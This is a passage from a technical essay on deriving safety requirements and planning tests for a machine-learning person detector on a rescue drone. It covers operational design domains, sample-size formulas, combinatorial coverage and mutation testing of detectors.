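The requirement includes a minimum of 5 lux because cloud and trees can make the ground much darker than the sun's elevation suggests. The test should also record the second pass. If that pass finds fewer than half of the people missed on the first, the 10 per cent limit is too loose.

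With 200 independent trials, the detector passes if it has at most 12 misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would pass about 80 per cent of the time. With 100 trials, the limit is 4 misses and the same detector would pass only 44 per cent of the time, so a small test can reject a good detector. If each flight covers four volunteers whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, and the service needs about 260 volunteer positions over 65 flights to match 200 independent trials.

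### What the standards ask

Patel and Jung summarise ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that defines triggering conditions, as requiring a manufacturer to evaluate how the system responds to those conditions and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. The manufacturer can derive targets for one component, such as a detector, from those criteria. The standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not explain what can be concluded in another.

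ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers systems that meet their safety requirements for only some of their possible inputs. According to Patel and Jung, the developers must identify when this happens and report it to the team building the surrounding system. For the drone, the detector's developers would have to tell the people who write the flight rules that the detector fails for small people at dusk.

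For road vehicles, SAE's standard J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) to include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as quoted in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar definition for any AI-based system. The paper divides the ODD into the permitted range of each parameter and the relationships between parameters.

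For the drone, separate ranges that permit dusk and permit people who appear 15 pixels long in the image also permit both together. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore needs a joint rule, such as a lower maximum altitude at dusk.

Current aviation guidance is less helpful on how strict a requirement should be. Pai notes that it does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective, so he had to develop his own method.

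### Drawing the boundary of the ODD

Experts usually write the ODD before development. Christensen and colleagues instead derive it from recorded conditions. Each record gets a score that is 1 at its own position and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new set of conditions x, the method combines the scores of all the records:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two nearby records each give conditions x a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The conditions belong to the operational design domain (ODD) if this score reaches a threshold. The method sets the threshold using separate records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10 per cent. This guarantee covers only new records that resemble the old ones.

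The method was tested on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operational design domain (ODD) was known. These parts work with positions and speeds, not images. Over 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79 and 74 per cent of all test conditions for the two parts. But the method accepted only 59 and 46 per cent of the conditions inside the ODD, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

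A simpler method, which draws a convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing all the records), handled gaps badly. In another test, it accepted 55 per cent of the points in a region the researchers had deliberately excluded, while the new method accepted 4 per cent. When the new method also received examples of excluded conditions, it accepted about 0.6 per cent.

Christensen and colleagues stress that dense data in a region of their ODD does not make operation there safe. If the service had flown hundreds of high-altitude missions at dusk, the method would include small people at dusk in the ODD even though the detector misses 40 per cent of them. The service could use the method to exclude conditions it has rarely recorded, and then also exclude any conditions where the miss rate is too high.

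Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from hazards instead. For a self-parking car, they first list what the system must be able to do and which conditions each ability depends on. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can cause a hazard, to trace each hazard back to conditions a sensor can measure. For the drone, the hazard would be ruling out a slope that has someone on it. Tracing it back would lead to a missed detection, then to too few pixels or too little light, and finally to altitude and sun elevation.

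The resulting categories still need to be checked against the detector. The "twilight" category runs from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, a range of about 13 stops. In the AegisBench tests, a loss of 4.5 stops was enough to make every detector miss every person. A detector that passed at 10 lux could therefore be useless through most of the category.

They also used a decision tree to refine the boundaries from simulated drives, but some of the published rules contradict each other. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 57 km/h inside it when there is little rain, so the two conflict at 60 km/h in light rain. If the first rule was meant to stop at 57 km/h, the car would be inside the ODD at 60 km/h but outside it at 50 km/h, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Someone should check that a learned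 boundary makes physical sense before it becomes a requirement.

Their runtime check turns the fault tree into a Bayesian network that also accounts for how complete the training data is and how uncertain the model is, as estimated with dropout. When a sensor detects rain, for example, the network recalculates the confidence that the detector is working safely. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulated drives can update them. The researchers demonstrated the check in the CARLA simulator but did not report whether the confidence values matched actual failure rates. Without that comparison, a value of 0.9 should not be read as a 10 per cent chance of failure.

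They measure data completeness as the share of the dataset that shows relevant scenes. By this measure, adding daytime images would make the drone's dusk data less complete, even though the dusk images would be unchanged. A data requirement should instead specify the number of separate flights in the condition cell, as the example at the start of this section does.

### Whether a target holds in another condition

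A threshold that meets a requirement by day may not meet it at dusk. Patel and Jung tested whether thresholds still hold when conditions change, using a limit on the share of accepted detections that are wrong. Their data came from laser ranging (LiDAR), so their figures do not apply to a camera that misses people.

The study used two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and KITTI, and trained four networks for each. One measure of uncertainty was how much the four networks disagreed about a box. The other rose as the networks became less confident that an object was present. The study repeated each transfer with five random divisions of the data.

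With each frame counted as independent and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold based on box disagreement exceeded the limit in all five divisions when it was moved from nuScenes to KITTI. It also exceeded the limit in one division under one change of distance and in three under another. Under a move to rain, it did not exceed the 1 per cent limit but did exceed a looser limit of 10 per cent.

Many of the thresholds that did meet the 1 per cent limit were of little practical use because they accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A system that accepts almost nothing makes few false detections, so Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects. The drone's requirement pairs its two bounds for the same reason, since the false-alarm limit stops a system from meeting the limit on misses by accepting almost everything.

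The table shows what changed in four of the transfers that exceeded a limit. Separation is the probability that a wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Change | Separation | Share of detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
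| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

These differences suggest different remedies. Uncertainty separated correct from incorrect detections less well at far distance, and a new threshold can't fix that without rejecting many correct detections. The uncertainty values shifted between the two collections, and choosing a new threshold on KITTI would correct for the shift. In rain, the separation between correct and incorrect detections held, but there were more incorrect ones, and they were spread differently over the frames. Rain may not have been the cause, since the drives also differed in other ways.

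Patel and Jung specify a response to each test result. If the system meets the target, the threshold can stay, provided that the system also meets the target for missed objects. If the system does not meet the target, the supplier can choose a new threshold for that condition or a stricter one for all conditions, or the manufacturer can restrict the ODD or add protection elsewhere in the vehicle. If the data are insufficient, the team should record more and treat the condition as unverified.

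Insufficient data was by far the most common result when they counted whole recordings instead of frames. Only 5 of 240 comparisons then gave a definite answer, compared with 168 before. To show that an error rate is below α with error probability δ, a test needs at least

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings, even if none contains an error. For a limit of 1 per cent, this is 299 recordings to choose a threshold at δ = 0.05 and 368 to test it at δ = 0.025. The nuScenes validation data had 150 recordings, of which 24 were in daytime rain. For the drone's limit of 10 per cent, the minimum at δ = 0.05 is 29 independent trials without a single miss.

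### Requirements from hazards or from weaknesses

A safety engineer could object that requirements should be based on what can go wrong in a search and what a competent person could see, rather than on the faults of the service's current detector. The next detector may handle dusk well and fail on snow. A team that studies its current detector may also be tempted to set a limit that it can meet, such as 45 misses in 100 because it now makes 40.

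The objection is right about the limit. The 10 per cent in the drone's requirement comes from the harm of crossing off an occupied slope, and it would be the same for any detector. Applied to the original table, with 100 people in each cell, it also changes which cells look acceptable:

| Cell | Misses in 100 | 95% upper bound | Meets the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, large | 4 | 0.089 | Yes |
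| Dusk, large | 10 | 0.164 | Not shown |
| Day, small | 16 | 0.233 | Not shown |
| Dusk, small | 40 | 0.487 | No |

An attribution would have drawn attention to small people at dusk, but the service can't yet rely on the detector for small people by day either. It also hasn't shown that flying lower at dusk would be enough, because that moves people into a cell with an upper bound of 0.164.

Hazard analysis can list darkness and distance as dangers, but it can't show that this detector misses four times as many small people as large ones, or that its performance changes near 30 pixels. The service needs measurements to decide where to draw cell boundaries and which cells to test most. It should keep the requirements for conditions that the current detector handles well, since its replacement might not.

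Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, combine the two approaches. They start with the needs of the people affected by a system, then search a simulator for situations where the system fails to meet those needs. With an automatic braking system, they found failures involving children, pedestrians crossing from left to right, and bad weather. A team can then change the system, make the requirement more precise, or revise the stated operating conditions.

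Narrowing the operating conditions is often the easiest response, and a team could exclude every condition in which the model fails without improving the model. Excluding extreme fog may be reasonable. But if 30 per cent of the rescue service's call-outs come at dusk, excluding dusk would also remove the drone from those searches. The service should record that loss next to the operating limit.

Human performance is a useful second reference. The service could show the dusk images to trained observers for as long as the detector's operator would have in a real search. If they found 92 of 100 people who appear small in the images, the images must contain enough information to find most of them, and noise could not be the main cause of the detector's 40 misses. If the observers missed most of them, the images might still contain enough information, because a network may detect patterns that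 people overlook.

Observers' performance can't serve as the safety limit, though. If they missed 30 of 100 people, a detector that matched them would still leave 15 unfound after two passes, three times the number the service accepts. The right comparison also depends on what the drone replaces. If the alternative at dusk is to wait until morning, a drone that finds 60 of 100 small people is well worth flying, as long as nobody treats a search with no detections as proof that no one is on the slope.

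## Planning test coverage from attributions

After writing its requirements, the rescue service still has to decide which test flights to make. Ordinary software testing is only a partial guide. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, note that life-critical aviation software has to pass tests of the conditions and decisions in its code. That approach doesn't suit a neural network, whose tests have to cover the inputs because those are what matter. Accidents can also involve several conditions at once, such as a white truck and the background that made a camera overlook it.

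### Counting combinations

The invented drone example has two values for lighting, two for size and three for terrain, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 condition cells. Testing all 12 is feasible, but each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number. Combinatorial testing sets a smaller goal, which is to include every combination of t values from different factors in at least one test. With t = 2, testers call it pairwise testing. The drone has 4 pairs of light and size, 6 of light and terrain, and 6 of size and terrain, or 16 in all. Each cell contains three pairs, so six well-chosen cells can cover all 16:

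| Light | Size | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Large | Grass |
| Dusk | Small | Grass |
| Day | Small | Rock |
| Dusk | Large | Rock |
| Day | Large | Forest |
| Dusk | Small | Forest |

The set needs at least six cells, because there are six pairs of light and terrain and each cell contains only one. This set leaves out small people at dusk on rock. If that appears to be the hardest combination based on an attribution, the service can swap "grass" and "rock" throughout the table and still cover every pair.

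The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in D, Uₜ is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean the number of combinations in the set.

Suppose the service has tested large people on grass by day and then changed one factor at a time. Its other four cells are small people on grass by day, large people on grass at dusk, and large people by day on rock and in forest. These five cells include every value of each factor but only 11 of the 16 pairs, a pairwise coverage of 0.69. One missing pair is dusk with small size, which has the strongest known interaction. The other four combine either dusk or small size with either rock or forest. Testing small people at dusk on rock and in forest would add two cells and cover all five missing pairs.

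### Coverage in driving datasets

In 2020, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied this method to driving images in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They described a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, using ten factors such as time of day, fog and the child's contrast with the background. These factors gave 11,520 combinations, and requiring a wet or icy road to reflect light reduced them to 9,216. The free program PICT covered every valid pair of factor values with 21 tests and every valid triple with 73.

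Random selection did worse. On average, 21 random tests missed about 28 of the 321 pairs, and 50 missed about 3. 100 random tests usually covered every pair.

They also tried adding a factor late. A model of roads and lanes with 15 factors needed 420 tests, and it still needed 420 after they added road friction as a sixteenth. But covering the new pairs took 63 extra tests if all the old tests had used normal friction, and usually none if friction had varied at random. The drone service can get the same benefit by varying and logging flying speed now, even before an attribution shows whether speed matters.

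For Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, they recorded whether each of 34 labelled classes, such as "car" or "tunnel", was present in each image. This gave 2,244 pairs of values. Thirteen tests generated by PICT were enough to cover them all, but the 2,307 training images covered 89.8 per cent and the 464 validation images 82.9 per cent. The validation images contained no tunnels, so they could not be used to test how a model handles tunnels.

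Testers don't need to fill every gap, however. Three classes, including the camera's own car, had the same value in every training image. I estimate from the published counts that these classes account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. If those pairs can't occur on real roads, coverage of the valid pairs is about 98 per cent. A coverage figure therefore depends heavily on which combinations the tester counts as valid.

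The study measured how complete the datasets were and did not test whether detectors fail more often on the missing pairs.

### Coverage and errors

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for comparing two datasets, which they hoped would help predict a model's performance. The set-difference coverage of T relative to S is

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in T but not in S. Suppose the drone's training images contain only the 11 pairs above and real searches involve all 16. The set-difference coverage of the searches relative to the training images is 5/16, or 0.31. The coverage of the training images relative to the searches is 0, because every pair in the training images also occurs in the searches.

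In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman describe a case where this asymmetry matched model performance. A model trained on images of planes in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images showed no drop on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10 per cent more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. Cody (2020), in *Certification in Operational Environments*, describes what appears to be the same case, with about 22,000 southern images and 10,000 northern ones, so the smaller collection had better coverage. Still, two transfers between one pair of regions can't show that coverage caused the difference in performance.

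Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a larger experiment on the MNIST digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations. They gave every image four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region in a map of images produced by an autoencoder. An image counted as covered if all six of its pairs occurred among the upright digits. The table shows five of the rotations:

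| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on the rest | Share of rotated pairs missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 0.07 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 0.05 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 0.10 |
| 60° | 31% | 10% | 0.07 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 0.09 |

At each rotation, images with a missing pair were clearly harder, so coverage helped to find difficult test images. But the last column hardly changed while overall accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent. The opposite measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, rose from 0.04 to 0.28 as accuracy fell. This is a problem for planning, because a tester mainly wants to know which operating conditions are missing from the training data.

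In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) applied this opposite measure to six tabular datasets. They calculated the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test cases and the share missing from the incorrectly classified ones. The two shares differed in nearly every case, which they took as evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

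Group size could also explain the difference. A small group of cases contains fewer combinations than a large one, so more of the training combinations will be missing from it. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time produces far fewer wrong cases than right ones, so the two shares would differ even if its errors were random. The one comparison with almost no difference involved a classifier that was right 48 per cent of the time, so its two groups were nearly equal in size. A fairer test would compare groups of the same size.

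The results also varied widely between datasets. Transforming the data to move the classes further apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced it in 3. These studies support testing a combination because it is missing, but not predicting an error rate from a coverage figure.

### Changing the plan

Attributions can improve a coverage plan because coverage gives equal weight to all factors and all pairs. If motion blur is found to cause many misses, flying speed should become a factor in the plan. If two bins have the same miss rate, the service can merge them. Combining grass and rock into "open ground" would reduce the 12 cells to 8 and the 16 pairs to 12. Four cells can cover those 12 pairs.

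Before merging two terrain types, the service should check that their miss rates are close for each combination of light and size. Grass and rock could have the same average miss rate even if objects were easier to detect on rock by day and harder at dusk. A low Shapley value is also not enough to justify merging a factor's categories if that factor hardly varied in the data.

Lanus and Freeman describe a more direct way to find out which metadata matter. For each combination of factor values, they build a training set without it, train a new model, and compare its performance on test images with and without the missing combination. They keep the training set size and network design the same. In satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, the type of natural environment and the hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall. Season affected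 only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle from straight down affected neither.

This method shows which gaps in the training data do harm, but it requires training a new model for every combination of factors. The drone service could limit it to the few factors that rank highest in an ordinary attribution.

Strong interactions call for tests of larger combinations. Suppose the service adds visibility (clear or half hidden) and speed (slow or fast), giving 48 cells. Six cells can still cover all the pairs. If the analysis suggests that small people at dusk are especially hard to find when half hidden, the service can test all eight combinations of light, size and visibility. These eight cells do so and also cover every other pair:

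| Light | Size | Visibility | Terrain | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Large | Clear | Grass | Slow |
| Dusk | Small | Half hidden | Grass | Fast |
| Day | Large | Half hidden | Rock | Slow |
| Dusk | Small | Clear | Rock | Fast |
| Day | Small | Clear | Forest | Fast |
| Dusk | Large | Half hidden | Forest | Slow |
| Day | Small | Half hidden | Forest | Slow |
| Dusk | Large | Clear | Forest | Fast |

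Testing every triple of the five factors would take at least 12 cells, because terrain and any two other factors already form 12 combinations.

### How many trials each cell needs

Estimating a cell's miss rate takes more than the one image needed to cover it. Patel and Jung's formula for the smallest error-free test gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 independent trials without a miss. Neighbouring frames of the same volunteer don't count as independent. Testing all 12 cells would take 708 trials. Testing only the six pairwise cells would take 354 but leave the other six unmeasured.

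A cell with a true miss rate of 40 per cent will fail this test. The chance of even 10 trials without a miss is 0.6 per cent, and the expected number of misses in 59 trials is about 24. More flights would only bring the measured rate closer to 40 per cent, so the service should improve the detector or restrict its use, then run a new test. It must not keep flying until it gets 59 successes in a row, because the 95 per cent confidence applies to a test whose length it fixed in advance.

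The rule of no misses also rejects good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 1 per cent in every cell would pass a single cell 55 per cent of the time and all 12 less than once in 1,000 attempts. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a larger test that limits both kinds of mistake:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

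Here p₀ is the limit, p is the rate the tester expects, α is the chance of rejecting a detector with rate p, and β is the chance of accepting one at the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution. With a limit of 5 per cent, an expected rate of 2.5 per cent, and α and β both at 5 per cent (z = 1.645), each cell needs 606 trials. The whole plan therefore needs at least 708 trials, and a service that expects an occasional miss should allow for more.

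The service may also want to divide its trials unequally. To estimate the average miss rate over equally common cells most precisely, it would give each cell trials in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the cell's miss rate. With 400 trials for the four cells of the original table, the split is 58 for large people by day, 89 for large people at dusk, 108 for small people by day and 145 for small people at dusk. But this lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.0177 with 100 trials per cell to 0.0169.

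Test flights are more useful where the result could change a decision. The detector missed 10 of 100 large people at dusk, so its true miss rate there could plausibly be 6 or 15 per cent. The service's limit is 10 per cent, so this combination of size and lighting should get more test flights. The detector has already clearly failed on small people at dusk, so new images of them would be more useful for training.

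### What a complete plan can miss

It is tempting to send the drone wherever the detector reports high uncertainty. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, combine that idea with coverage to choose which data people should label for training. One of their methods gives each example the priority

entropy × Σ (1/t for each missing t-way combination)

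Adding a small person at dusk on rock to the test set with 11 pairs would cover three missing pairs and one missing triple, for a sum of 3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. A large person at dusk on rock would add only one pair and one triple, for a sum of 0.83. If the detector scores the small person at 0.02 and the large one at 0.6, their entropies are 0.14 and 0.97 bits. Multiplying each sum by its entropy gives priorities of 0.26 and 0.81. The large person comes first, although the small one covers more missing combinations and the detector almost certainly misses it.

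In Katragadda and colleagues' tests on six tabular datasets, this method gave the best result in six comparisons, and a method based on uncertainty alone did so in seven. It may work well for choosing training data, but a safety test must not skip confident errors. The service should first give every cell a fixed minimum number of trials, then use reported uncertainty only to allocate the remaining flights.

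A plan also can't cover a factor nobody listed. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region in early MNIST experiments, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because the other three factors hardly changed as the digits rotated. If nobody records wind, the 12 cells could look complete even when every test took place on a calm evening. The service should keep some flights for ordinary search conditions, without choosing the weather or the slope, and look for anything the misses have in common.

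The listed conditions cover only part of what an image contains. At a rotation of 90 degrees, the network got only 21 per cent of the covered digits right. Similarly, all 59 trials in one drone cell could show people in orange jackets on the same slope, so the service should vary the volunteers, their clothes, their posture and the site within each cell. Lanus and Freeman add that early coverage measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although a model also learns from how often it occurs. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* lists newer measures that compare these frequencies.

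### Weighting the cells

Equal numbers of trials make weak cells easy to find, but the average result may not describe real searches. Suppose 50 per cent of the people in real searches appear large by day, 20 per cent small by day, 20 per cent large at dusk and 10 per cent small at dusk. The overall miss rate is

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.112

compared with 0.175 in a test with equal numbers.

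Wiesbrock (September 2026) argues that combinatorial tests can't establish a system's accuracy without such frequencies. He proposes a probabilistically extended ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur in the ODD, with a probability for each combination. Nobody could enter all those probabilities by hand, so the user gives the overall frequency of each value and a simple description of how the factors depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the rest. The detailed example is an automatic train, with its track, signals and weather.

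The drone shows how much these dependencies can matter. In the frequencies above, 30 per cent of people are at dusk and 30 per cent appear small. Those two figures alone would allow the share who are both, q, to be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. The overall miss rate is

0.094 + 0.18 q

so it could lie anywhere between 0.094 and 0.148. The 0.18 is the interaction between dusk and small size. If the two factors did not interact, q would not affect the overall rate at all. An attribution can therefore show which dependencies the team needs to estimate carefully.

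Attribution can also help testers decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock recommends splitting them until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each group, but admits that testers can rarely do this systematically. If a factor has a large effect within a group, that is a reason to split the group further.

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may fail to detect at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses people with dark skin at twice that rate, but it misses people with light skin so much less often that the average is still about at the limit. He therefore applies the limit to each group separately.

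Sampling flights by their real frequency would leave too few trials in rare conditions. If a cell made up 1 per cent of searches, a plan of 708 trials would include about seven from it. Even with no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be 35 per cent. The service should instead fly the minimum number of trials in each cell and weight the results by real frequency afterwards. Wiesbrock allows this kind of reweighting but warns that it changes the statistical significance. The weighted rate is also only as reliable as the frequencies, so the service should recalculate it for several plausible mixes of conditions.

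### Judging a test set with altered detectors

Testers can also ask whether a set of images is demanding enough to reveal a weakened detector. Mutation analysis does this by making altered copies of a program, called mutants, and checking whether the tests notice the change. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, made mutants of object detectors by applying dropout while they processed images. They used rates from 10 to 50 per cent and dropped either separate units or whole blocks. One of their scores is

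lost detections / (lost detections + matched detections)

A detection is lost if the original detector made it and the mutant did not. Suppose the drone's detector finds 60 of 100 small people at dusk, and its mutants find an average of 45 of those 60. The score is the average share of detections lost, which is 15/60, or 0.25. If the detector finds 96 large people by day and the mutants find an average of 94 of them, the score is 0.02. Many of the small people detected at dusk were nearly missed, so images of them are more useful than the daytime images for revealing a slight loss of performance.

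Lu and colleagues tested detectors from three kinds of robot. For one face detector, they compared images with different numbers of faces:

| Faces per image | Images | Mutants noticed | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1,416 | 100% | 49.9% |
| 4 to 9 | 309 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 10 or more | 88 | 100% | 19.2% |

The share of detections lost distinguished the three sets, but the usual score, the share of mutants noticed, did not, because one clearly changed image is enough for a mutant to count as noticed.

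A set's score also depends on the detector. One robot uses five detectors to find stickers on laptops. For four of them, at least one of two sets of computer-generated images scored higher than the real photographs. The fifth lost 27.4 per cent of its detections on the real photographs and 4.9 per cent on each generated set. If the rescue service changed its detector, it would have to score its test images again.

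The score leaves out everyone the original detector missed. In the drone example, the 40 small people it fails to find at dusk have no effect on the 0.25. A set made up entirely of missed people would have no score at all, even though the detector failed on every person in it. Lu and colleagues noticed a related effect. When they increased the dropout rate for some detectors, the uncertainty of the matched boxes stayed flat or fell, probably because the mutants missed the hard objects, leaving only boxes for the easy ones to compare.

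Randomly switching off parts of a network also has different effects from dusk, blur or a rock half hiding a person, so a high score does not show that a test set represents those conditions. The service could use mutants to choose among spare images within a cell, for example for a short test repeated after every software update. It should still choose the cells from its requirements and attributions, and judge the detector by how many volunteers it misses.
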